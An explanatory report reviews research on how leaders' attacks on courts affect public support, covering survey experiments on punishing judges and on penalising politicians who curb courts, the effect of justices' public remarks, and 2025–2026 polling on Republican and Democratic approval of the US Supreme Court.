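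The eight men had been convicted of serious crimes, including murder and sexual assault. Most of the men the government had earlier sent to a prison in El Salvador had no criminal record, so a judge who protected them was a less promising target for attack. Trump called the eight "monsters", and officials accused Murphy at a press conference of trying to protect the men. When the government took the case to the Supreme Court, its lawyer complained that Murphy had forced the government to use the Djibouti base, but did not mention that most of the order followed the Justice Department's own suggestions.

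Democracy Docket treats the press conference as evidence that the administration engineered the dispute, but a government that simply wanted the men deported might also have held one. A few weeks later, the site reported that the campaign had not swayed Americans. Large majorities still thought Trump had to respect the authority of federal courts, and more people said the president was exceeding his powers than said the courts were exceeding theirs.

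O'Donohue's most dramatic numbers come from El Salvador. In 2018, 83% of Salvadorans said that a president would not be justified in dissolving the highest court, even in very difficult times. In 2021, President Nayib Bukele dismissed all the judges of the Constitutional Court, along with the attorney general, and more than 70% of citizens supported him. The two questions differ, because someone can oppose dissolving a court but accept new judges on it. The change also reflects people's feelings about Bukele more than their reaction to any ruling, so it supports O'Donohue's point about loyalty to leaders better than his account of court-baiting.

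### Judges who rule on the Confederate flag

Court-baiting can work only if people turn against judges over a ruling they dislike. A political scientist tested this in August 2019 with two survey experiments, published in 2026, about the Confederate flag, which some Americans see as a symbol of Southern heritage and others as a symbol of slavery and white supremacy. Participants read short news stories in which no politician spoke, so the experiments measured reactions to judges and their rulings without an attack.

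The first experiment had 1,437 White respondents. In some stories, a judge with a typically White name let states keep flying the flag on public property. In others, a judge whose name suggested he was White, Black, Muslim or Latino let states ban it. One comparison group read about a judge who required insurers to cover people with existing illnesses, a policy popular in both parties. Another read about a judge who let states rename roads and bridges.

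Respondents then rated seven ways of responding to the judge, including making him resign, fining him, investigating his family's finances and ignoring his decision. Their answers were combined into a score from 0 (complete rejection of all seven) to 1. Respondents were also divided into three equal groups based on their answers to a standard set of questions about race. The table shows how much support for the penalties rose among the most liberal and most conservative thirds, compared with people who read about health insurance.

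| Ruling | Racial liberals | Racial conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| White judge allows the flag | +0.29 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| White judge allows a ban | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.27 |
| Black judge allows a ban | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.22 |
| Muslim judge allows a ban | +0.12 | +0.25 |
| Latino judge allows a ban | +0.13 (not significant after correction for multiple tests) | +0.30 |

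Racial liberals and racial conservatives both became more willing to punish a judge who ruled against their views, and this held among both Democrats and Republicans. Racial liberals' support for penalties rose from 0.17 to 0.46 when the judge allowed the flag, and racial conservatives' support reached between 0.41 and 0.49 when a judge allowed a ban. These scores are near the middle of the scale, which means that people no longer firmly rejected the penalties, but few were enthusiastic about them.

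Perceived bias rose even more. Among racial liberals, it went from 0.13 to 0.72 on a 0-to-1 scale when the judge allowed the flag. Racial conservatives' ratings of judges who allowed a ban were between 0.67 and 0.72. Once the researcher took perceived bias into account, the 0.29 increase in racial liberals' support for penalties shrank to 0.11. This is consistent with people punishing judges because they think the judges are biased. But respondents answered both sets of questions in the same survey, so some may have wanted to punish the judge first and then called him biased to justify it. Racial moderates also saw bias in the rulings, but their support for penalties hardly increased.

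The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison group. People were more lenient towards the judge who had helped patients, with an average penalty score of 0.22, than towards the judge in the story about roads and bridges, who averaged 0.35. Compared with the roads story, the flag rulings had no significant effect on White respondents as a whole. Racial conservatives were still clearly harsher towards three of the four judges who allowed a ban, by 0.13 to 0.17, while racial liberals were 0.17 more lenient towards the White judge who allowed one. Part of the apparent punishment for an unpopular ruling therefore reflects people's leniency towards the judge who helped patients.

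The wording of the stories may also have made the judges look biased. In both comparison stories, the judge said his decision was consistent with federal law. In the flag stories, he called the flag either "a symbol of culture and heritage" or "a symbol of hate and disunion", and praised or urged on lawmakers. These remarks sound political whichever way he rules, and even people who agreed with the decision rated him somewhat more biased than the judge in the health insurance story.

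In the second experiment, with 1,171 Latino respondents, only the ruling in favour of the flag raised average support for penalties, from 0.35 to 0.51. Racial liberals reacted most strongly, with support reaching 0.58, while racial conservatives' reactions to the bans were too weak to be reliable. The flag probably means less to Latino conservatives than to White ones. A leader who wants to provoke anger at a court therefore needs an issue that his own voters care about, and Erdoğan's devout supporters had cared about the headscarf for years.

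### When a court cancels an election

Few rulings disappoint voters more than one that annuls their candidate's victory. In 2017, Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the re-election of President Uhuru Kenyatta. According to Juzgenbayev's summary, Bartels, Horowitz and Kramon (2023) report that Kenyatta's supporters were afterwards much less likely to support judicial power in general and the courts' power over elections in particular. These attitudes are close to diffuse support.

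Kenyatta's supporters had a strong reason to be angry about the ruling even without encouragement from politicians. But Kenyatta also denounced the judges in public afterward, so his supporters experienced the defeat and the attack almost together. The Kenyan case therefore shows that people withdraw support from a court that overturns their candidate's victory, but not how much support they would have withdrawn if Kenyatta had accepted the decision politely.

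In Zambia, by contrast, Kerr and Wahman (2021) found, again according to Juzgenbayev, that when courts annulled election results, the winner's supporters lost confidence in the integrity of the elections, but the courts' legitimacy seemed to suffer little. Perhaps these supporters blamed the people who had run the election rather than the judges. The stakes were also lower, since Zambian courts have annulled parliamentary results but never a presidential election. An unpopular ruling therefore doesn't automatically damage a court, and a leader who wants it to may have to persuade his supporters that the judges are to blame.

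### A Czech ruling described in four ways

Juzgenbayev's experiment used one ruling and varied only how he described it. In that ruling, from February 2021, the Czech Constitutional Court struck down parts of the electoral law, including the use of the D'Hondt method, a formula for turning votes into seats that tends to favour large parties. Juzgenbayev recruited people between June and August 2023, mainly through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Of the 1,996 who completed the survey, 1,312 passed an attention check.

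A control group read a plain account based on the Court's own language. Everyone else read the same account with one of three additions:

- a populist version, which pointed out that the judges were unelected, that most had trained in a small academic network at two universities, and that elected members of parliament had passed the law
- a partisan version, which said that the ruling had made it harder for the respondent's preferred party to compete
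- a procedural version, which said that the Court had waited more than three years and then announced its decision unexpectedly, eight months before an election

None of the additions had a significant effect on diffuse support, which Juzgenbayev measured with questions similar to Nelson and Gibson's. He had preregistered a prediction that all three would lower it. He had also expected the populist version to have a larger effect on people with populist attitudes, men, working-class respondents and people without a degree, but found no clear evidence that it did.

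The mild wording is one possible reason. The populist version doesn't accuse the judges of dishonesty or deny that they may review election laws, so it falls short of an attack. Every version also included the Court's reason for the ruling, that the old method undermined the equality of votes, so people received a defence along with the criticism. Yet mild descriptions have had some effect elsewhere. In an experiment in Norway and Portugal that Juzgenbayev cites, Magalhães and colleagues (2023) found that telling people who had appointed the judges made the courts seem less fair than a purely legal account did, though perceived fairness may be easier to change than diffuse support.

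The additions also had no named speaker. Andrej Babiš, the populist billionaire who was prime minister when the Court made its ruling, had often attacked the courts. But nobody in the experiment read that he or any other politician objected to this decision, so his supporters had no cue to follow. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Dinas (2019) studied the British Supreme Court's ruling on Brexit and found that populist framing made a negligible difference to whether people accepted it. They also found that support from elected leaders may make people more willing to accept a ruling they dislike. If leaders can help a court this way, they can presumably harm it too, but the Czech experiment didn't test this.

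The ruling was obscure. In a pilot survey, only 4.9% of respondents said they knew a lot about it, and another 20% said they knew something. Juzgenbayev chose it partly for that reason, because people with no opinion about a decision should be easier to influence. But they may also have no reason to care about it. A seat formula is unlikely to anger people the way the Confederate flag does, and by 2023 the election it affected was over.

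The partisan version should have made the ruling matter more to people by telling them that their own party had suffered. Supporters of small parties may have doubted this, since the change came at the expense of some large parties. People who followed news about the Court reacted no differently from people who didn't, which makes it less likely that earlier coverage of the ruling had already settled their opinions.

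The sample is harder to rule out as an explanation. Respondents were younger, better educated and more trusting of institutions than Czechs in general. Juzgenbayev argues that this should have made an effect easier to find, because people who start with high support for a court have more room to lower it. They do, but trusting people may also be the hardest to turn against a court. He found no sign that any group reacted more strongly, although he acknowledges that the experiment may have been too small to detect such differences.

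Voters of populist parties, including Babiš's, had lower diffuse support for the Court before reading anything. Years of hostile rhetoric may have caused this, or people who distrust courts may be more likely to vote for populists. National polls offer little evidence that Babiš did much damage. Confidence in the Constitutional Court rose from a low of 46% in 2010, before he entered government, to 64% in 2019, while he was prime minister, and was 62% in 2023. Scholars whom Juzgenbayev cites say the Court succeeded partly because it avoided socially controversial decisions. If they are right, Babiš had few unpopular rulings to use against it.

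## When voters punish the attacker and when judges' replies help

A leader who attacks a court may also lose public support. Many theories of judicial independence assume that voters who respect a court will turn against a politician who tries to weaken it, and that politicians usually leave courts alone for that reason. The political scientist Georg Vanberg wrote in 2015, "Public support provides a shield for judicial independence." Driscoll and Nelson quote him in *The Costs of Court Curbing* and object that few researchers have checked whether voters behave this way. To protect the court, a voter may have to help elect someone whose policies on taxes or abortion she hates.

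Most of the evidence on how voters punish politicians who attack courts concerns court curbing, such as a plan to take cases away from a court, rather than hostile words. A politician who only insults judges gives voters less to punish, so the penalties below may overstate how voters respond to a verbal attack.

### A senator who would limit the Court

In August 2021, Driscoll and Nelson ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Everyone read about a senator seeking re-election. In one version, he supported a plan to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases on controversial issues such as abortion, school prayer and LGBT rights. In another, he opposed the plan, and in a third he only issued a statement honouring the Court. The senator belonged to the respondent's party, the other party or an unnamed party.

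The researchers combined four answers into a score from 0 to 1: approval of the senator, approval of his proposal, willingness to campaign for him and intention to vote for him. When the text named no party, a senator who backed the plan scored 0.29, which was 0.14 lower than one who opposed it and 0.19 lower than one who only praised the Court. Some of this penalty is dislike of the plan, because the score includes approval of the proposal, and people can dislike a plan and still vote for the senator who backs it.

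Respondents liked the senator who praised the Court better than the one who defended it against the plan, so a politician may lose a little support just by joining the argument.

Respondents penalised a senator for backing the plan even when he belonged to their own party. This penalty was smaller than the one for a senator whose party they did not know, at least when the comparison was with a senator who defended the Court. But it was not significantly different from the penalty for a senator from the other party. Party had a much larger effect on the level of support. A senator who backed the plan scored 0.42 among respondents from his own party and 0.19 among those from the other party. The 0.42 was almost exactly what a defender of the Court scored when respondents did not know his party.

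Driscoll and Nelson also asked people to divide a hypothetical $1,000 among the senator, his main challenger and a different Senate race. The table shows how the amounts changed when the senator supported the plan instead of opposing it.

| Respondents | Senator's party | To the senator | To his challenger | To another race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Not stated | −$132 | +$134 | No clear change |
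| Everyone | Respondent's own | −$104 | +$29 | +$75 |
| Top third in diffuse support | Not stated | −$330 | +$326 | No clear change |
| Top third in diffuse support | Respondent's own | −$264 | No clear change | +$237 |

Without a party label, people moved their money directly to the challenger. When the senator was from their own party, they took money away from him but sent most of it to another race. Even people with the strongest diffuse support for the Court would not pay to defeat a senator from their own party. If they imagined that the money sent to the other race would go to a candidate from their party, the party as a whole lost nothing.

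Respondents gave very little to a senator from the other party, whatever his position on the plan. Among the third of respondents with the lowest diffuse support, the senator's position did not affect how much they gave, regardless of his party.

### The Court against everything else on the ballot

Real voters know more about candidates than where they stand on the Supreme Court. Driscoll and Nelson therefore also ran a conjoint experiment, in November 2019, with 1,000 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. In each of 15 contests, respondents chose between two invented candidates. Ten contests matched a Democrat against a Republican, and the other five matched two candidates from the respondent's own party, as in a primary. The candidates took opposite sides on college tuition, tariffs on China, background checks for gun buyers and discrimination against LGBT people. They also disagreed about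 one of five proposals to curb the Court.

In contests between the parties, respondents were about 4 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate who supported court curbing. They were 13 to 15 points more likely to choose one who supported background checks or protection for LGBT people, and about 25 points more likely to choose one from their own party. Respondents chose 59.5% of the candidates from their own party who wanted to curb the Court, but only 36% of those from the other party who did. In the primaries, where voters could punish a candidate without helping the other party, the penalty was still only about 6 points.

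A 4-point loss can decide a close race, but Driscoll and Nelson note that half of the winners of open congressional seats get more than 60% of the vote, so they would still have won with a penalty of this size.

Only the third of voters with the highest diffuse support for the Court significantly penalized a candidate who wanted to curb it. They were 15 points less likely to choose that candidate. Driscoll and Nelson found a similar result in the first experiment, when they compared a senator who backed the plan with one who opposed it. Strong supporters of the Court may have more influence in an election than in a survey, because they tend to know more about politics, and people who know more about politics are more likely to vote.

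Both experiments took place before *Dobbs* and before the decline in diffuse support that Davis and Hitt found in both parties. Fewer people probably now feel strongly enough about the Court to punish a politician for attacking it, and they may not be the same people as before. Bartels and Kramon (2024) found that support for judicial power shifts with presidential politics and landmark rulings, and that *Dobbs* changed the gaps between the parties.

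Voters' reactions could also depend on the type of curbing. Taking cases away from courts is fairly routine in the United States, where Congress passed 378 provisions of this kind between 1943 and 2005, according to a count that Driscoll and Nelson cite. Voters might punish a politician much more for removing judges, and less for adding them. In an article on court packing, Nelson and Driscoll distinguish packing from curbing because politicians who pack a court usually want it to keep its authority and use it in their favour. A voter who likes the expected rulings might not see packing as an attack on the court.

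### Courts compared with an agency

If the public is especially protective of courts, voters should punish a politician more for weakening a court than for weakening another public body. Driscoll and Nelson (2023), in *Are courts “different?”*, tested this with 1,586 Americans in the summer of 2019. One group read about a senator's bill to restrict the Supreme Court's ability to decide cases on accommodations for LGBT students in public schools. A second group read about a bill to restrict the Department of Education's power to regulate those accommodations, and a third read about a bill to name a post office after Benjamin Franklin.

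The department was a demanding comparison because its officials, like judges, have strong job protection and are supposed to be impartial. But it was less popular than the Supreme Court. Only 45% of respondents said the department was doing at least a pretty good job, compared with 65% for the Court.

On a similar 0-to-1 score, the senator with the post office bill got 0.52, the one who targeted the department got 0.45 and the one who targeted the Court got 0.39. Targeting the department therefore lowered the score by 0.07, and targeting the Court lowered it by a further 0.06. Voters might protect an agency, including one that oversees AI, somewhat less than they protect a court.

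The extra 0.06 came mainly from respondents judging a senator of the other party, who lost 0.10 more for targeting the Court than for targeting the department. The difference was 0.03 for a senator of the respondent's own party and 0.05 for one with no stated party, and both could be due to chance. These results don't show that the senator's party mattered, because a difference can be significant in one group and not in another even if both groups react alike.

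When Driscoll and Nelson looked only at whether respondents intended to vote for the senator, they found no extra penalty for targeting the Court, even among people from the other party. The test covered only one issue, and some respondents may have welcomed a limit on the Court's power to protect LGBT students.

### When a court finds that the government broke the law

In *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (2025), Driscoll, Nelson and Jay Krehbiel use a series of survey experiments to make a more hopeful argument, that courts people see as independent do make breaking the law more politically damaging. In Penn State's *Professor’s new book examines public perceptions of independent courts*, Nelson suggests judging a country's commitment to democratic principles by its courts.

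One way this could work is through information. Few voters can tell whether an executive order is legal, and they expect the opposition to call it illegal whether or not it is. A ruling against the government from a court it does not control is better evidence that the order is illegal. If voters think the government's opponents control the judges, they learn much less from the ruling, so a leader who expects to lose in court could gain a lot by accusing the judges of bias.

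In an interview with Grossmann, *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, the three researchers said that Americans in their studies responded well to courts that struck down executive action, and that party did not seem to interfere. But in the experiments with senators, party easily outweighed the Court. The situations differ because a senator who proposes a bill has broken no law, and no judge has told voters that he did anything wrong. The researchers also see risks in practice, where dozens of judges were limiting the president's actions through arcane rules while Republicans attacked the courts' right to oversee him.

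Reactions to rulings in Kenya and to the Confederate flag stories were much less favorable to judges. Voters may accept a court's finding that a government acted illegally if they don't feel strongly about the policy, but resent it if it takes away something they want, as happens in court-baiting.

Rulings may also change few minds. *The Minimal, Parallel Modern Effect of Courts on Public Opinion* pools 114 estimates from 21 experiments published between 1981 and 2025, with 31,523 participants in total. In the experiments since *Citizens United* in 2010, courts' average influence on opinion was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 52nd. Earlier estimates were larger, but they came from studies with less statistical power. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction, which fits the book's finding about party.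 Media framing of a decision mattered more on average than the decision itself, so a leader who gets his version into the news first may be able to weaken the ruling's influence on opinion.

### European voters and their own governments

Voters outside the United States can also face a conflict between a court and a government they like. In *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence*, Engst and Gschwend studied this conflict in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each of their 11,352 respondents made six choices, each between two reform packages. A package described a reform of the country's highest court, who proposed it and how the judges reacted.

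Three of the reforms would limit the court's independence:

- the government would name half of the judges
- parliament would have to reconfirm every judge every three years
- parliament could override a ruling with 75% of its members

The fourth would only give the court more administrative staff.

Respondents liked the staffing reform best and letting the government name half of the judges least. But they were only 3 percentage points less likely to choose a package with regular reconfirmation of judges, and 7 points less likely to choose one with a parliamentary override, even though reconfirmation would make judges depend on the politicians they are meant to check. Engst and Gschwend can't tell whether people missed the threat or thought an elected parliament was entitled to such powers. In either case, a government with a loyal majority could take advantage by acting through parliament.

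Government supporters had the most to gain from weaker courts, but on average they also preferred extra staff to letting the government name half of the judges. Engst and Gschwend regard this as a hard test of commitment to judicial independence, and it is harder than asking people whether they approve of independent courts. However, the researchers counted as supporters the third of respondents who placed themselves closest to the government ideologically, which could include people who would never vote for it. Their estimate also averages over all the reform's possible proposers, including independent experts. And respondents chose between reforms, so they could reject a bad one without having to vote against their government.

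Supporters resisted least where politics was most polarised. They were more likely to accept the government naming half of the judges in Hungary and Poland than in Germany, the Netherlands or Sweden. The comparison covers nine countries that differ in many other ways, and Engst and Gschwend do not claim that polarisation caused the pattern.

The judges' reactions are evidence on whether courts can defend themselves. In each package, the judges warned that the reform "potentially threatens", "threatens" or "definitely threatens" their ability to work independently. Stronger warnings reduced support for a reform, including among government supporters. They had more effect in countries where people trusted the highest court more. Each extra point of trust on an 11-point scale was associated with an effect about 2 percentage points larger. Warnings had weaker effects in Hungary, Poland, Spain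 and France. If attacks reduce trust in a court, its judges will find it harder to persuade people.

The judges objected to every package, even one that only offered them more staff. Engst and Gschwend can therefore show that a strong warning works better than a mild one, but not that a warning works better than none.

### Justices who speak for the Court

US Supreme Court justices often defend the Court in speeches and interviews. Glennon and Strother (2019), in *The Maintenance of Institutional Legitimacy in Supreme Court Justices’ Public Rhetoric*, studied televised interviews from 1998 to 2016 and found that the justices' main goal was to reinforce the Court's legitimacy. Their usual message is that judges follow the law and not a party, which answers the charge that the justices are "politicians in robes". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, for instance, said that the Court is "not comprised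 of a bunch of partisan hacks".

Christopher Krewson's *Save this Honorable Court* (2019) tested the effect of a real speech. He randomly assigned law students who had reserved places at a public talk by Justice Sonia Sotomayor to take a survey either just before or just after it. Since both groups had chosen to attend, any difference between them should come from the talk and not from the kind of student it attracted. Students surveyed after the talk thought better of Sotomayor and had different beliefs about how much law matters in judges' decisions. They also saw the Court as less politicised, according to LSE's summary.

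In a separate experiment, Krewson had some people read news coverage of the speech before answering questions. They came to see the Court as less political and showed more institutional loyalty, which is close to diffuse support. This is the more useful result for courts, because far more people read about a justice than hear one speak, and most readers, unlike the audience at the event, are not law students who signed up to attend.

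Logan Strother and Colin Glennon conclude from three experiments in *An Experimental Investigation of the Effect of Supreme Court Justices' Public Rhetoric* (2020) that justices' remarks outside court can strongly influence how legitimate people think the Supreme Court is. But the remarks had no effect on people who disapproved of one of its decisions. This is a serious limit because an unpopular ruling often gives a leader the opportunity to attack.

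The listener's politics also matter. For *Are You Talking to Me?*, Williams and Christiani (2023) surveyed 1,351 Americans in March 2022. Some read an invented news article in which Justice Elena Kagan explained that the Court is a legal body, not a political one. Others read a version with Barrett instead. The two versions differed only in the justice and the word describing her, "liberal" or "conservative". A control group read nothing.

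Among people who passed at least one attention check, both articles made the Court seem less political and more legitimate on average. The reactions of liberals and conservatives were different:

| Readers | After reading Kagan | After reading Barrett |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Court much less political (−0.82 on a 5-point scale) and more legitimate | Court less political (−0.48) but no more legitimate |
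| Conservatives | Court less political and more legitimate | Much the same as after reading Kagan |

Kagan therefore improved the Court's legitimacy among both liberals and conservatives, while Barrett improved it only among conservatives. Williams and Christiani suggest that conservatives may have been easier to persuade because the Court was already ruling their way. Barrett's appointment was also more recent and had been bitterly contested, so liberals may have been reacting to her in particular. Sharing a justice's gender also helped, but only within ideological groups. Liberal women who identified strongly as women responded more to Kagan, and conservative women with the same strong identification responded more to Barrett.

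Because the control group read no article, the experiment can't separate the effect of the justices' argument from the effect of seeing any respectful story about the Court. Each article included a photograph of the justice in her robes, and Gibson's theory of positivity bias predicts that such symbols raise support even without an argument.

### Replies that last, and the people they reach

Most of these researchers measured opinion immediately after people heard or read a justice's words. *Return of the Justice* (2025) describes an experiment with a follow-up survey five to nine days later. Respondents read one of eight news messages or were in a control group. Each message emphasised unanimous decisions, nonpartisanship, ethical commitments or judicial restraint, and half also mentioned current divisions on the Court. Most messages, including some that mentioned the divisions, improved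 attitudes, and the effects persisted until the second survey. Appeals to nonpartisanship produced the largest and most lasting gains.

The researchers measured approval of the Court, how political it seemed and opinions of the justices' character. None of these is diffuse support, the attitude that protects a court's powers, so the longest-lasting effect on record may not extend to it. A week is also short compared with a years-long campaign of attacks. Williams and Christiani count about 144 public appearances by the justices a year between 2014 and 2019, or roughly 16 for each justice, and a president can attack the Court that many times in a month.

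None of these experiments showed the same people both an attack and a reply. The messages in *Return of the Justice* that mentioned divisions come fairly close, but a divided court is a much milder problem than a dishonest one. In the 2023 video experiment, nobody watched both Trump's attack and the prosecutor's defence. A judge who answers a popular leader could lose approval among the leader's supporters, as the prosecutor did, although a prosecutor who is trying to convict that leader is a more obvious opponent than a judge.

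An attack seems to work mainly on people who trust the attacker. The voters most likely to punish a politician for curbing a court are those with strong diffuse support for it, and the ones who could hurt him politically are his own voters who also value the court. In the donation exercise, these voters took $264 from a senator of their own party. Armaly warned that a politician can turn the same voters against the court in advance.

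The conjoint results give a rough idea of how much a politician might gain by weakening support for the Court. If the one-third of voters who strongly support the Court penalize him by 15 points and the rest don't penalize him, the average penalty is 5 points. If his attacks persuaded a third of those strong supporters to stop caring about the Court, the average would fall to about 3.3 points. This assumes that diffuse support itself makes people punish a politician. Driscoll and Nelson couldn't assign diffuse support at random, so the cause could be something correlated with it, such as political knowledge.

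Justices' replies persuade people who already approve of the Court's recent decisions and people who share the speaker's ideology. In 2022, they also persuaded conservatives regardless of which justice was speaking. When a conservative president attacks the Court, the justices most need to persuade conservatives, and the 2022 results suggest that either Kagan or Barrett could have done so. But at that time the Court was giving conservatives much of what they wanted. After it ruled against Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship, many of his supporters had reason to disapprove of its decisions, and Strother and Glennon found that justices could not persuade people who disapproved.

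## Trump's attacks and American opinion of the courts in 2025 and 2026

When Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, Republicans had little reason to distrust the Supreme Court. Six of its nine justices were conservatives, including three Trump had appointed, and 84% of Republicans approved of the Court's work. By September 2026, the Court had rejected two of his most important policies, and he had denounced some of the justices responsible. Republican approval had fallen to 71% in the same series of polls, and another pollster had found a much steeper drop.

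### From Judge Boasberg to Justice Barrett

Trump's first targets in his second term were lower courts. In February and March 2025, district judges blocked several of his policies, including cuts to federal funding for the states. On 15 March, James Boasberg, a district judge in Washington appointed by Barack Obama, told the government to stop deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law from 1798. Three days later, Trump called for Boasberg's impeachment. Chief Justice John Roberts replied the same day that impeachment is not an appropriate response to disagreement over a judicial decision.

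The Supreme Court itself became a target on 20 February 2026, when it held that a law on economic emergencies does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump called Barrett and Neil Gorsuch, two of his appointees who voted against him, "an embarrassment to their families", The Straits Times reports. Taken alone, the phrase is a personal insult that falls just short of an attack, because it doesn't deny that the two justices were honest or impartial.

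On 30 June the Court struck down Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship, the rule that almost everyone born in the United States is a citizen. In September it rejected his new rule on postal voting, and he published a long post complaining about these two defeats and a third. He objected to the justices' loyalty rather than their reading of the law, writing that they were "not the people I interviewed" for the job (Lotz, 2026, *Americans have never trusted the Supreme Court less*).

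The Court also gave Trump much of what he wanted. It allowed stricter asylum rules and the construction of a White House ballroom, and it let him dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Republicans who judged the Court by the outcomes of its rulings therefore had reasons to be pleased as well as angry.

*Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines* (Conway, 2026) lists 11 national polls from this period. The table shows approval of the Court in each poll and the main events since the previous one.

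| Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Events since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | 84% | 19% | Trump takes office |
| March 2025 | 79% | 31% | Trump calls for Boasberg's impeachment |
| May 2025 | 78% | 31% | |
| July 2025 | 81% | 18% | |
| September 2025 | 81% | 19% | |
| November 2025 | 74% | 17% | |
| January 2026 | 78% | 17% | |
| April 2026 | 70% | 19% | Tariff ruling; Trump insults Gorsuch and Barrett |
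| May 2026 | 76% | 20% | Court narrows the Voting Rights Act |
| July 2026 | 74% | 22% | Rulings on birthright citizenship and agency heads |
| September 2026 | 71% | 19% | Court allows the ballroom |

Each poll includes only a few hundred Republicans. With 400 in each of two polls, the change between them has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so small changes mean little. The largest drop in Republican approval, 8 points, came between January and April 2026, around the time of the tariff ruling and Trump's reaction to it. Approval had regained 6 of those points by late May. In the meantime, the Court had narrowed the Voting Rights Act, a decision that 73% of Republicans favoured, according to the Marquette Law School Poll's *New Marquette Law School national survey finds 61% think Trump wins* (2026).

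After the birthright ruling, approval was only 2 points lower than in May. Republicans had also become less satisfied between September and November 2025, months before the Court ruled on tariffs. The series therefore shows a gradual decline, with perhaps one sharp reaction that largely faded within weeks.

### Why the polls disagree

Other pollsters found much larger losses. Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) reports that Republican approval fell from 79% to 58%. *The Supreme Court's Approval Ratings Have Dropped. Does It Matter?* (Root, 2026) reports that in NBC News polls of registered voters, the share of Republicans with high confidence in the Court fell from 53% in 2024 to 35% in 2026.

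| Pollster | Measure | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Job approval, all adults, by telephone | 79% (September 2025) to 58% (July 2026) | Almost unchanged, at 12% in July 2026 |
| Marquette | Job approval, all adults, online | 81% (July 2025) to 74% (July 2026) | 18% to 22% |
| NBC News | High confidence, registered voters | 53% (2024) to 35% (March 2026) | 4% to 9% |

The NBC figures are the hardest to compare with the others. Only people who had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence counted as confident, while 40% of all voters chose "some". A Republican who moved from "quite a bit" to "some" would leave the confident group but might still tell another pollster that he approved of the Court. The comparison also starts in 2024, under a different president, and ends in early March 2026, so it covers the tariff ruling but not the birthright ruling.

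The other two pollsters asked almost the same question, so their disagreement is harder to explain. Part of it comes from people with no opinion. In Gallup (2026), the full results of the July telephone survey, 58% of Republicans approved, 36% disapproved and 7% had no opinion. In the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), approval and disapproval add up to 100%. Excluding the Republicans with no opinion raises approval in the telephone survey to 62%, which narrows the gap between the two July polls from 16 points to 12.

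The size of the drop in Republican approval also depends on the starting point. The 79% in September 2025 was close to the Republican record of 80%, set in January 2001, just after *Bush v. Gore*. Jones and Hogenboom-Jones report in *Record Party Gaps in Job Approval of Supreme Court, Congress* that the figure was 75% in July 2025. From July 2025 to July 2026, Republican approval therefore fell by 17 points in the telephone polls and by 7 in the online ones.

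The telephone interviews began on 1 July, the day after the birthright ruling, and the online survey began three weeks later. Republicans' anger might have faded in between, as it seems to have done after the tariff ruling. But overall approval in the next Gallup poll, in September, was 34%, only a point higher than in July, so there was no general recovery. Some people may also answer more frankly, or more carefully, when speaking to an interviewer than when responding online, though neither pollster tested this.

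Chance could account for much of the remaining difference between the telephone and online polls. If each telephone poll included about 350 Republicans, the 21-point fall has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points. The 7-point fall in the online polls over the same ten months has a margin of about 6 points. A true decline of 12 or 13 points would just about fit both. Republicans almost certainly became less satisfied with the Court, but the widely quoted 21-point figure probably overstates the decline.

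### The Democrats' earlier break with the Court

Republicans account for most of the recent fall in overall approval, from 42% to 33%. If three adults in ten are Republicans, the 21-point fall among them takes about 6 points off the national figure. Yet the 58% of Republicans who still approved in July was slightly above their average since 2000, according to Gallup. The national figure reached a record low because Republican approval was only about average while just 12% of Democrats and 35% of independents approved.

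Democrats' trust in the courts had fallen sharply well before 2025. Lotz reports that 58% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of trust in the judicial branch in 2020, compared with 23% in September 2026. Their diffuse support for the courts also fell. In Davis and Hitt's surveys, which measured support on a scale from 0 to 1, Democrats scored 0.11 lower than Republicans in September 2020. Democrats' score had dropped by 0.13 by May 2022, after someone leaked a draft of the *Dobbs* decision, and it dropped another 0.07 after the ruling, for a total of 0.20 in under two years. Different organisations ran the 2020 and 2022 surveys, so part of the 0.13 drop could reflect a change in how they found respondents.

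Davis and Hitt attribute the partisan split over the Court to both *Dobbs* and a series of fights over appointments, beginning in 2016 when Senate Republicans refused to consider Obama's nominee Merrick Garland. Republicans argued then that a vacancy should wait for the voters, but the Senate confirmed Barrett shortly before the 2020 election. The new majority then decided several major cases along party lines, including the one that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution. Other attitudes, such as approval of the Court and the belief that justices are politicians in robes, account for almost three-quarters of the gap in diffuse support between the parties. Trump contributed to this split far more by appointing justices than by criticising them.

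By late 2024, Democrats' diffuse support for the Supreme Court seemed to have reached its lowest point, while Republicans' was close to its level in the early 2010s. Democrats had little support left to lose, which limited how much Trump's attacks could reduce it, but the Court had also come to rely on Republicans for support.

In Armaly's experiments, people who disliked a politician became more supportive of the Court when he attacked it. Democrats showed no comparable increase in 2026, when their approval of the Court was 17% in January, 22% in July and 19% in September. Most of them apparently did not see the Court as Trump's opponent. In the Marquette Law School Poll in July, 77% of Democrats thought it ruled for his administration often or fairly often. Only 17% of those Democrats approved of the Court, compared with 37% of Democrats who thought it rarely or never ruled for him.

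Trump's hostility may even have hurt the Court among Democrats. In the same poll, 76% of them believed the justices were going out of their way to avoid a ruling he might refuse to obey. A president who threatens to defy rulings can make his opponents suspect that judges are giving in to him, even if they aren't.

### Rulings, attacks and general discontent

The rulings and Trump's reaction to them are the obvious explanations for the Republican decline. Gallup suggests that Republicans gave more weight to his defeats than to his victories. John Malcolm, who runs a rule-of-law institute at a conservative foundation, told Bloomberg he attributed the drop to Trump.

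Rulings can lower approval of the Court without a president attacking it. In 2015, after the Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide and upheld a central part of Obama's health-care law, Republican approval of the Court fell to 18%. Obama welcomed both rulings, but leading Republicans denounced them, so Republican voters still heard criticism from their own side. The reaction in 2026 was mild by comparison.

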